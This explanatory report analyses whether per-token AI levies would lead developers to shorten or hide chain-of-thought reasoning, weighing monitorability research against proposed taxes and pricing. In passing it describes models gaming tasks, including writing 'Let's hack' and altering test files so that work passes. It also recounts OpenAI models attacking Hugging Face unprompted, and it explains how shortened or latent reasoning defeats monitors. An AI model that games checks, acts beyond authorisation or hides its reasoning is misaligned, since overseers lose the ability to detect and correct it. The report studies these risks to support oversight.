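# Would per-token levies push AI developers toward shorter or hidden model reasoning?

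## Reasoning tokens, monitoring and taxes on use

A token levy is a tax on AI use that rises with the number of tokens, or small chunks of text, that a model processes. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would introduce one. Most providers already bill business customers by the token, so a tax authority could use their counts. But many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can make up most of the tokens counted. Developers read it to catch models that cheat or take unauthorised actions. A token levy would therefore fall partly on text that serves as safety evidence. To reduce their tax, developers might train models to write less of this text or to do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

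Direct evidence is lacking on whether per-token levies would lead developers to shorten or hide model reasoning, so the answer has to come from how such levies work, what firms did under earlier taxes, and experiments on models.

### Tokens and the bill

A token is often part of a word. Short, common words are usually one token each, while a rare name or a line of code is split into several. Developers split text differently, so the same sentence can have different token counts on two models.

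A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, the network processes all the tokens so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one and adds it to the end of the text. An answer of 160 tokens takes about 160 of these steps, and each uses computing power.

Reasoning models run the same step, but their developers have trained them to write out their working before they answer. They do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts the network towards whatever led to high scores. The working is called the chain of thought, and the tokens in it are called reasoning tokens. A model may use it to restate the problem, try a method, identify a mistake and start over. Every new token depends on the earlier ones, so the model can use intermediate results from the chain of thought in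 the rest of its answer.

Providers mainly bill for input tokens, which make up the prompt, and output tokens, which make up the reasoning and the answer. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, states that reasoning tokens have the same price as answer tokens. *Reasoning Tokens*, the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, gives the same rule. A reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted for billing?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, adds that cached input (prompt text the provider has stored from an earlier request) is priced separately.

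Suppose a programmer asks for a short script that swaps the rows and columns of a small table. OpenAI's guide includes a sample usage record, not tied to any particular request, that can stand in for the bill:

| Part of the exchange | Tokens | Billed as | Raw text visible to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 75 | Input | Yes |
| Chain of thought | 1,024 | Output | No |
| Answer | 162 | Output | Yes |
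| Total | 1,261 | | |

The model processes a 75-token prompt, then generates 1,024 tokens of reasoning and a 162-token answer. The programmer pays for all 1,186 output tokens but sees only the answer, about a seventh of them. Halving the reasoning would have cut the total of 1,261 tokens, including the prompt, by 512, or 41%, while halving the answer would have cut it by 81, or about 6%. Anyone trying to lower the count for a request like this will therefore look at the reasoning first. The proportions change when a customer attaches a long document, because the prompt can then contain more tokens than the reasoning and answer combined.

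Reasoning token counts also vary with the difficulty of the task. OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. Customers can partly control the count through the reasoning effort setting on many models, which on OpenAI's models can run from "none" to "xhigh". They can also cap the number of output tokens, but if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer.

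### Why developers read the reasoning

Models often write down what they are about to do, even when they should not do it. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that its reasoning models commonly wrote plain phrases such as "Let's hack" when they set out to subvert a task, and that a second language model, called a monitor, could read the text and flag the misbehaviour. The developer can then block the flagged response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review.

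*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of why this works. The position paper, by around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gives two reasons, and the difference between them matters a good deal for a tax.

One reason monitoring can work is that models have to write out some of their reasoning. Nearly all leading models use a network design called the transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. Within a single step, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. A calculation with enough successive stages therefore has to pass through the text at some point. People can understand this text by default because models learn to write from human language. The other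 reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could finish without it. Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring that relies on this tendency less robust, though still able to catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. They also say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do so.

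A model's chain of thought can be candid because developers typically score only the final answer during training, which puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. The chain of thought can therefore contain an intention to cheat that training would have removed from the answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and most later work builds on this definition. The property might be whether the model cheated, or something harmless, such as whether it relied on a hint. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model, because a more capable monitor can learn more from the same chain of thought and some models write chains of thought that are harder to interpret.

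This is a much weaker requirement than a complete account of the computation. Suppose a coding model cannot make its program pass a set of tests, so it alters the tests. If its chain of thought contains one line about changing the test file, a monitor can correctly predict the cheating, even though the text leaves out nearly everything the network did to find the file and choose the edit. If the model instead writes pages of accurate working about the program but never mentions altering the tests, the fuller text does not help a monitor predict the cheating. A model can therefore be easy to monitor for one kind of behaviour and hard to monitor for another, as OpenAI found when its models scored well in general but very low on one test of reasoning about sycophancy.

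Researchers use the word faithfulness for how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as the more concrete target and measures two aspects of it, legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (roughly, whether the text includes the reasoning that matters). Shortening the text can reduce its legibility or its coverage.

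### A fragile opportunity

Korbak and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring an opportunity for safety, but a fragile one, because it depends on how developers train models today. They describe several ways to lose it. Much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could let the text drift away from readable English. Developers could score the chain of thought directly for style, inoffensiveness or brevity, which would make it reflect the model's decisions less well. Scoring the answers can also affect the chain of thought, since the same network writes both. And new network designs could carry out long reasoning internally, without text.

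A per-token levy could harm monitoring by encouraging shorter reasoning. It would make each reasoning token more expensive, and developers could respond by strengthening the length penalty, a term in the training score that marks down longer reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say a length penalty might lead a model to skip important steps in its written working. OpenAI's December 2025 study likewise lists limits on reasoning length among the reasons training could harm monitorability. Neither passage measures the effect of a tax.

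In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release), and weigh the results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A developer that sees monitorability fall during training might, for example, go back to an earlier version of the model. They allow that a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large improvement in the model's behavior. They also warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety on tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

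By late 2026 monitoring had become part of daily operations at OpenAI. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system that begins with activation probes, which measure the numbers inside the network. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further layer of automated investigation, and then people respond, aiming to step in before an incident escalates. The probes do not need written reasoning, so OpenAI could still monitor its models without readable text, but it would lose a good deal of information. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, that reading the chains of thought was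 one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened.

Readable reasoning may decline regardless of tax policy. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Anyone judging a levy's effect will have to separate it from this expected decline.

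### Three meanings of "hidden"

Commentators use the phrase "hidden reasoning" for three quite different situations, and a levy bears on each of them differently.

In the most familiar one, the provider withholds the text from customers. OpenAI does this and offers a summary instead. Other providers show the reasoning. Together AI, which runs models from several developers, returns it in a separate field ahead of the answer. Customers and outside researchers complain about withholding, but the developer and its monitor still have the full text. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that developers publish chains of thought, because exposure could create pressure to train models to produce reasoning that looks safe. Withholding also doesn't reduce the tax if the levy counts the tokens a model generates, so the 1,024 reasoning tokens in the sample bill would still count in full.

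Reasoning can also be hidden because the text has become too short to follow. Much shortening is harmless, and a monitor loses nothing it needs when a model stops repeating itself or checks a sum once instead of four times. But if the model no longer mentions that it is altering a test file, for example, or reduces its working to a private shorthand, the developer can have the whole text and still be unable to tell what the model was doing.

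Lastly, some computation, known as latent reasoning, never becomes text. OpenAI's Astra model has made this a subject of dispute. According to Kahn, part of the model uses a method called recurrent depth, which lowers the computing power needed for each prompt and leaves some of the reasoning outside natural language. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote in a post quoted in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". After press reports about the design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the company had limited the method so that the reasoning stays legible. Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed the position paper the year before. Developers have commercial reasons to adopt such methods even without a levy. Kahn notes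 that many businesses were already complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

A developer's own monitor loses evidence only when the reasoning text becomes too short to follow or when the model reasons internally instead of writing its reasoning out. Both changes also reduce the number of generated tokens, so the worry that a per-token levy would encourage them is worth taking seriously.

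The distinction between necessity and habit suggests that a modest levy would first remove the text a model writes only from habit, because the developer can cut it without losing anything it can sell. Cutting text the model needs to reach a correct answer would lower performance, which gives the developer a reason to stop. This is an inference from the position paper's account of why models write, and no experiment with a tax has tested it.

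### The terms of the tax

The tax base is the quantity that a government taxes. For a tax on AI use, it could be tokens, computation, electricity, revenue or profit. The rate is what the taxpayer owes on each unit of the base.

A flat per-token levy charges a fixed sum per token, while a percentage (ad valorem) levy charges a share of the price. The difference is large because token prices vary so much between models. For example, if one model's output sells for $10 per million tokens and another's sells for $1, a flat levy of 50 cents per million adds 5% to the first price and 50% to the second. A 5% levy adds 50 cents to the first and 5 cents to the second. These prices are invented, but whenever two tokens differ in price, a flat levy adds a larger percentage to the price of the cheaper one.

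A tax's effect on a company's behaviour depends much more on the marginal rate, meaning the tax saved by using one token fewer, than on the total the company pays. Suppose a developer owes $10 million a year. If the sum is a fixed licence fee, shortening a chain of thought saves no tax. If it comes from a flat levy on every token, each token removed saves the full rate. An exemption for the first billion tokens would give a small firm under that threshold no tax incentive to cut tokens, while a large firm far above it would still save the full rate on every token it cut.

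Under a percentage levy, the tax saved by shorter reasoning depends on how the customer pays. If customers pay by the token, each reasoning token removed slightly reduces both revenue and tax. If they pay a fixed monthly subscription, revenue and tax stay the same however long the model reasons. Developers who sell subscriptions already have a reason to prefer short reasoning, because the subscription has to cover the computing power each token uses. A levy on tokens would add to that reason, by an amount that depends on which tokens the law counts and who has to pay.

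## Identify what a proposed levy counts and who pays it

People use the name "token tax" for several different charges. Some proposals would charge a fixed sum per token, and others would take a share of what customers pay for tokens. At least one proposal that commentators group with these would take a share of revenue without counting tokens. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists the token tax and the AI revenue tax as separate options. The distinction matters for model reasoning because a developer has a tax reason to shorten it only if using fewer tokens lowers the tax bill.

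### What to ask of a draft

To judge whether a proposed levy would push developers toward shorter or hidden reasoning, a reader needs to know whether the charge is a flat sum or a percentage, which tokens count, who owes the money, and which models and uses are exempt. Campaign documents and interviews rarely include all of these details.

Comparing flat rates requires a common unit. Two campaign plans from 2026 describe their rate as "a fraction of a cent" per token or unit of data. The investor Mark Cuban proposed less than 50 cents per million tokens, which is under one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token. A levy of a tenth of a cent per token would also fit the phrase "a fraction of a cent," but it would come to $1,000 per million tokens, more than 2,000 times Cuban's rate. On the 1,261-token sample request in OpenAI's guide, Cuban's levy would add less than a fifteenth of a cent, while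 the tenth-of-a-cent levy would add $1.26.

In the same request, reasoning's share of the tax base depends heavily on which tokens the law counts. The 1,024 reasoning tokens make up 81% of the base if the levy covers all tokens, 86% if it covers only output, and none if it covers only the answer. In the last case, a developer could double the length of the reasoning and owe nothing extra. A percentage levy would instead depend on the provider's prices, so on OpenAI's models it would tax reasoning and answer tokens at the same rate.

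A draft should also specify whether the levy counts tokens sold or tokens processed. Developers process many tokens they never sell, both when their own staff use the models and during reinforcement learning. A tax at the point of sale would not cover those tokens, but a tax on processing could charge the developer for long reasoning during training, when the model develops its writing habits.

If the provider owes the tax, every taxed token reduces its margin unless it raises prices, and a provider that trains its own models can train them to produce fewer taxed tokens. If a business customer owes it, the customer can turn down the reasoning effort or switch to a model that writes less, and the developer sees the effect in its sales. Providers and developers are sometimes different companies. A levy on providers would fall on Together AI, for example, and the developers whose models it runs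 would have only an indirect reason to change them.

Exemptions determine where the incentive applies. Common candidates for exemption are open-weight models (whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run them), use on a person's own computer, purchases by businesses, and research. An exemption can also shift use from taxed models to untaxed ones without changing how any model reasons.

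### Six proposals compared

Cuban made his proposal in May 2026, and the Korean technology news site Digital Today reports its main terms. A few weeks earlier, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, called for a 10% surcharge. Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor of California, included a token tax in the jobs plan his campaign announced in *Tom Steyer Unveils "A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era" Plan*. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who ran for the US Senate, proposed what her campaign called "a modest fee on commercial companies' AI usage" (quoted in The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax*, 2026).

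The two remaining proposals come from people who work in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, by three Oxford researchers (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), presents a percentage surcharge as an agenda for technical research.

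| Proposal | Rate | What it counts | Who owes it | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban | Flat, under 50 cents per million tokens | Tokens, with no stated split between prompt, reasoning and answer | Commercial AI providers | Open-source models; use on personal devices |
| Weinberg | 10% | Charges for tokens | Customers, with AI companies collecting | None named |
| Steyer | Flat, a fraction of a cent per unit | "Units of data" that large AI companies process | Large AI companies or their corporate customers (unclear) | Individuals' own use, by implication |
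| McMorrow | Flat, a fraction of a cent per token | Companies' AI use | Companies that use AI | Individuals' own use, by implication |
| Amodei | 3% | Revenue from model use | AI companies | None named |
| Irwin and colleagues | Percentage (10% in their example) | The provider's charge for tokens when a customer uses the model | AI companies | Business-to-business sales |

The plans from Cuban, Steyer and McMorrow tax the number of tokens, regardless of their price. In a reply to Cuban summarised by The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman objects that a million tokens would be taxed the same whether they produced spam or valuable legal analysis. He adds that a fixed tax per token becomes a heavier burden as token prices fall. A levy set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems, because it falls with the price.

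Weinberg's surcharge and the Oxford design both depend on customers being billed for tokens. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a $1 charge that produces 10 cents of tax. Chatbot subscribers pay a monthly fee instead, so a law on these lines would have to specify whether part of that fee counts. Amodei's version avoids this question by taxing revenue, which doesn't necessarily change when reasoning gets shorter.

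Steyer's plan is less clear about who would pay. The campaign describes a tax on "corporate AI use" and, in the same sentence, a charge on data that large AI companies process. If a bank buys tokens from OpenAI, the bank might owe the tax under the first description, while OpenAI might owe it under the second. "Unit of data" is also less precise than "token", and a law would have to define it.

Accounts of McMorrow's plan differ on which companies would be taxed and how its fund would be financed. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes a token tax on all companies using AI and a separate fund that companies automating away jobs would pay into. NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* reports that a tax on large corporations' AI use would finance the fund.

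Both campaigns would tax business use, but Irwin and colleagues would exempt it, following an argument that the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood made for Brookings. If a software firm pays tax on the tokens it uses, and its customers pay tax on theirs, the taxes add up and raise the price of the final product by more than the stated rate. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax only the final sale to a consumer, as American sales taxes broadly aim to do.

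The choice greatly affects which reasoning the tax covers. A company that uses an AI agent to write code for its own product would pay under McMorrow's plan but owe nothing under the Oxford design. Korinek and Lockwood also give the example of a fee per thousand words generated. If such a fee counted only the words that reach the consumer, it would leave out a hidden chain of thought.

### Why the proposers want a levy

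Data centres are straining the American power grid, and Cuban argues that one benefit of a levy on tokens would be to push providers to improve tokenisation (how they split text), caching, routing and the regional placement of computing. Routing means sending each request to a suitable model, so that easy questions need not go to expensive ones. None of these methods requires a shorter chain of thought. But under a flat levy, a provider would save the same amount per token whether it cut reasoning or improved its engineering, so it would have little reason to prefer the engineering.

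Cuban expects the levy to raise about $10 billion a year at first, which he would spend on reducing the federal debt or helping workers displaced by AI. Raising that much at his maximum rate would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, or roughly 55 trillion a day, and a lower rate would require more.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, replied that providers already have enough economic reason to be efficient, and that the tax would make foreign models more attractive. He also warned that the government would have to build a system to track all AI use. If Luckey is right about efficiency, providers are already under pressure to limit reasoning length, and the levy would add little to it. Cuban's energy argument works only if the levy is big enough to change what providers do.

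Most of the other proposers mainly want to raise money for people who lose work to AI. Weinberg chose 10% because it roughly matches what he says employers pay in payroll taxes, so the surcharge would also weaken the incentive to replace workers. He would collect the money now, hold it in a protected fund, and decide later how to spend it, since nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs. Steyer would put the proceeds into a state wealth fund for infrastructure, clean energy, housing, education and health care. According to Transformer, McMorrow would use hers to support food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

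Amodei also said AI-driven job losses could require new sources of tax. He called his 3% levy a "reasonable solution to the problem" while conceding that it went against his own economic interest. Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York, proposed a "modest tax on AI consumption" to help fund direct payments to Americans, as Axios reported in *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots.

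Irwin and colleagues add that AI companies can book their profits in low-tax countries, so a country that uses a lot of AI may collect little tax from them. A token tax due where customers use the tokens would give that country a share. They also think governments could enforce the tax, because the cloud companies that run the models could check the token counts. They partly agree with Cuban on efficiency, since they expect the tax to make providers split text into fewer tokens and so save energy.

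A government that wants a levy mainly for revenue would lose money under a flat rate if models' reasoning got shorter. It could exempt reasoning tokens and make up the difference with a higher rate on other tokens. That exemption would be harder to reconcile with Cuban's aim, because reasoning tokens also use electricity.

### H.R. 10044

The most developed proposal is a bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 6 August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Its official purpose begins "to impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage", but the number of tokens does not directly determine the tax.

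PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, describes two ways to calculate the tax. The first multiplies the fair market value of the tokens a company processed by a token percentage. The second adds certain dealings with related companies to what the company received for AI services, then multiplies the total by a transaction percentage. The company owes whichever amount is larger. Counting these dealings makes it harder for a developer to reduce its tax by selling cheaply to an affiliate.

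The bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That is broad enough to cover prompts, reasoning and answers, and probably the pieces that models divide images and sound into. Under this definition, reasoning tokens would count even when the customer never sees them.

The tax would fall on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. PRIA reports that some research and nonprofit uses would be excluded. The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, and could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

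According to the sponsor's summary, Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A hospital could owe tax if it ran such a model to replace its billing clerks, but might not if it used the same model to give them better information. Tax officials would have to judge the purpose of the deployment, which is much harder than counting tokens. Cuban would exempt open-weight models.

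The rates would be 2% for tokens and 3% for transactions while the U-4 unemployment rate is 5.0% or lower, and would rise when it goes higher. U-4 is an official measure that counts the unemployed plus people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. The receipts would pay for a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, which would make grants to create jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure.

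Casar had proposed a different tax ten weeks earlier, in May. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) called for measuring both the number of tokens and the computing power used to train and run models, so that companies could not game the token count. Providers would pay the tax, at a higher rate for AI that big corporations use. By August, Casar had replaced computing power with revenue. He told the New York Times, in an interview that the Montana news site MATR reposted as *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), that taxing the higher of two measures stops companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token".

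The worry about gaming was therefore the same in both versions, and Casar did not explain in the interview why he now preferred revenue as the second measure. Long reasoning uses computing power whether or not the model writes it out, so the May plan would have taxed it in either form. A levy on revenue might not tax long reasoning more than short reasoning, because customers may pay the same for a good answer however the model reached it.

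Like Cuban, Casar welcomes some of the tax's effect on behaviour, but his concern is jobs. He argues that the tax system now rewards automation, because an employer who replaces a worker stops paying payroll tax. If an AI tax slowed adoption by large companies, he writes, that would be "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt. When MATR's interviewer raised the view of many economists that corporate taxes would be more efficient, Casar answered that profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI raises more as AI use grows. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whom Leddy quotes, expect a specific AI tax to slow adoption but to do "far less than its supporters hope".

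### When cutting tokens would save tax under the bill

A company owes the larger of the two amounts, so fewer tokens reduce its tax only when the token-based amount is larger. At the starting rates of 2% of token value and 3% of the transaction base, the token-based amount is larger when token value is more than 1.5 times the transaction base.

A company that sells all its tokens at market prices will normally be well below that line, because its token value is about equal to its revenue. A company that sells subscriptions could be above it. If its subscribers pay $20 a month and use tokens that would cost $40 at the per-token price, its token value is twice its revenue. The table shows what happens when two hypothetical companies, each with $100 million in transactions, cut their token value by a fifth and their revenue stays the same.

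| | Sells by the token | Sells subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction base | $100 million | $100 million |
| Token value before the cut | $100 million | $200 million |
| Token branch (2%) | $2 million | $4 million |
| Transaction branch (3%) | $3 million | $3 million |
| Tax before the cut | $3 million | $4 million |
| Token value after the cut | $80 million | $160 million |
| Token branch after the cut | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
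| Tax after the cut | $3 million | $3.2 million |
| Saving | None | $800,000 |

The subscription company could keep reducing its levy until it had cut token value by a quarter, to $150 million. At that point both branches give $3 million, and further cuts would not reduce the levy.

Even above the line, cutting cheap tokens would save a developer much less under the bill than under a flat levy. Removing a million tokens worth $1 in total would save 2 cents under the bill, compared with almost 50 cents at the top of Cuban's range. If those tokens were worth $10, the bill's saving would be 20 cents. Because the saving depends on token value, a developer that halved its reasoning but doubled its price per token would save nothing, provided the Treasury accepted the new price as the market price.

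Two drafting choices could bring more companies into the token branch. The first is which tokens count. The sponsor's summary refers to the value of tokens that companies sell, and PRIA's to tokens processed. If the law counted all tokens processed, free use, staff use and perhaps training would add to token value without adding to revenue. A developer with many free users could then pass the 1.5 mark even if it sold the rest of its tokens at full price. The second is how the Treasury values tokens used under a subscription. The list price for business customers would give a higher figure than dividing the subscription fee by the tokens used, which would automatically make token value equal to revenue.

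The 1.5 threshold is 3% divided by 2%, so it stays the same at higher unemployment only if both rates rise in the same proportion, for example to 6% and 4%. If each rate rose by two percentage points, to 5% and 4%, the threshold would fall to 1.25. A company with $100 million in transactions and $140 million in token value would then move into the token branch, where it would save 4 cents for each dollar of token value it removed, until token value reached $125 million. A drafter who doesn't want rising unemployment to strengthen the incentive to cut tokens should make the bill's formulas raise the two rates in proportion.

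### Where the proposals stand

As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. The House referred H.R. 10044 to its Education and Workforce Committee and its Ways and Means Committee, and neither chamber has voted on it. Ro Khanna of California joined as a cosponsor on 20 August. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

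Steyer's and McMorrow's plans are campaign pledges. Steyer promised to put his tax to California's voters if elected governor, and McMorrow would have needed a Senate seat to pursue hers. Winners of the November 2026 elections take office in January 2027, so neither pledge could have produced a law by now. Cuban's idea has not become a bill, and Digital Today judged legislation unlikely when he announced it. Weinberg has offered to support bills that follow his outline. Amodei suggested his 3% in a 2025 interview, and the Oxford paper calls for further research before anyone sets a rate.

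No country or state appears to charge a per-token levy. In June 2026 governments were still looking for a workable way to tax AI, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. General sales taxes and value-added taxes can already apply to AI subscriptions, but they take a percentage of the price.

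## Work out how much the levy adds to the cost of longer reasoning

No per-token levy is in force, so nobody can observe how one changes the length of model reasoning. But a simple calculation can estimate the size of the effect by comparing what an extra reasoning token adds to an answer with what that token costs, before and after the levy.

### The best length, with and without a levy

Longer reasoning usually improves an answer, but each extra token tends to add less than the one before. One formula with this shape puts the value of an answer after L reasoning tokens at

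A − B·L^(−b)

A is the value of the answer the model would reach with unlimited reasoning. The second term is the shortfall from stopping after L tokens. B sets the size of the shortfall, and b sets how fast it shrinks as L grows. If b is 0.5, a model has to reason four times as long to halve the shortfall.

Each token costs c, and the levy adds t. It pays to lengthen the reasoning until the next token adds only as much value as it costs. The next token adds about bB·L^(−b−1), so at the best length

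bB·L^(−b−1) = c + t

which gives

L = (bB / (c + t))^(1/(1+b))

The best length with a levy, divided by the best length without one, is (1 + t/c)^(−1/(1+b)), because A and B cancel. The percentage cut therefore depends only on b and the ratio of the levy to c, so estimating it doesn't require knowing what an answer is worth.

The main estimates use an assumed value of b = 0.5. The table shows how much shorter the best chain of thought becomes at this value and two others.

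| Levy as a share of c | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | Most the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 6.2% | 4.7% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 43% | 37% | 29% | 50% |

The last column is the limit as b approaches zero. A wrong guess about b can change the estimates by about a third, but the effect of a 2% levy would still be small.

Market data give a rough check. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, made a preliminary estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, meaning a 1% rise in price goes with a fall in use of slightly more than 1%. With b at 0.5, the formula gives an elasticity of 0.67 for reasoning length. It makes sense that the measured figure is higher, because customers can also respond to a price rise by sending fewer requests or switching models,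 neither of which shortens a chain of thought.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Real models don't follow this curve exactly. *DART* (2025), which presents a method for shortening reasoning, plots accuracy against reasoning length and finds an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy improves little at first, then rises steeply, then levels off. The best length also varies with the difficulty of the problem. When the rise is steep, the best length is near the start of the plateau, and a moderate levy hardly changes it. But if the levy makes reasoning to that length cost more than the added accuracy is worth, the customer's best choice is to turn reasoning off.

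An experiment with a small Qwen model shows how that could happen. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model scored 53.0% using 1,943 tokens per answer with reasoning switched off, and 77.1% using 8,728 tokens with it on. The extra 6,785 tokens raised the score by 24.1 percentage points. If tokens cost 60 cents per million, reasoning is worth paying for when a correct answer is worth more than 1.7 cents. A levy of 50 cents per million would raise that threshold to 3.1 cents, so a customer who values a correct answer at 2 cents would switch reasoning off. If tokens cost $40 per million, the same levy would raise the threshold only from about $1.13 to $1.14.

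The formula also wrongly assumes that more reasoning always helps. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested several ways of controlling length during training and found that accuracy in mathematics and coding peaked at an intermediate length. Beyond the peak, individual answers varied more, but the most common answer kept improving, so a customer who takes a majority vote over many answers could still benefit from longer reasoning.

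Near such a peak, a levy shortens reasoning less than the formula predicts. Suppose accuracy falls symmetrically on either side of a peak at 10,000 tokens, and cost already limits reasoning to 8,000 tokens. A 10% levy would then reduce it to 7,800 tokens, a cut of 2.5% compared with 6.2% under the formula.

In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) analysed 151 runs of current models on seven benchmarks and found sharply diminishing returns above a moderate reasoning effort. Raising GPT-5.5 from "high" to "xhigh" effort added 0.3 percentage points on a set of hard science questions and, judging by their scores, used about 1.7 times as many tokens. In some cases more effort lowered accuracy. Reasoning helped most on tasks where each step depends on the last, such as competition mathematics, and least on tasks that mainly test recall. Customers could therefore cut much of the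 reasoning on recall tasks without losing much accuracy, and a levy might prompt some to do so.

### Price or running cost

For customers who pay by the token and choose the reasoning effort themselves, c is the provider's price, because they weigh the answer against that price. For a provider that sells subscriptions at a fixed fee, c is the running cost, meaning the hardware, power and maintenance needed to produce another token. Running cost also applies to tokens a developer uses itself, such as those generated in training, if the levy counts them.

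A developer that sells by the token earns more per request when reasoning is longer, but customers compare the cost of finishing a task and may leave for a model that needs fewer tokens. Competition therefore makes the customer's price matter to the developer. Irwin and colleagues want economists to model pass-through, the share of a tax that sellers add to their prices, because nobody knows how large it would be for tokens. The price calculations below assume that sellers pass on the whole levy.

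Developers rarely publish their running costs, but Wani and colleagues, who work for the server maker Lenovo, show how to calculate the cost per token. They put the five-year cost of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips at $1.013 million, or about 0.63 cents per second, and divide that by the number of tokens produced per second. At an illustrative 1,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $6.33, and at 10,000 per second they cost 63 cents. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens would add 8% to the cost at the slower speed and 79% at the faster one, so a flat levy adds a larger percentage to costs as a company's hardware gets faster. These figures assume the server is always busy, and one that sits idle part of the time costs more per token.

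### Current prices

In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price was $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same price for the model of that name. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap open-weight Chinese model, costs 60 cents off-peak and $1.20 at peak hours, as Franzen (2026) reported for VentureBeat when the model launched. OpenAI also sells a cheap closed model, GPT-6 Luna, at 50 cents.

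The table applies two levies to these prices. One is a flat 50 cents per million tokens, the maximum in Cuban's proposal, and the other is a 10% surcharge like Weinberg's. Each model starts with a best length of 10,000 reasoning tokens, and b is 0.5.

| Model | Output price per million | Flat levy as a share of price | Best length with flat levy | Best length with 10% surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
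| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $40.00 | 1.25% | 9,920 | 9,380 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10.00 | 5% | 9,680 | 9,380 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | $1.20 | 42% | 7,930 | 9,380 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.60 | 83% | 6,680 | 9,380 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 100% | 6,300 | 9,380 |

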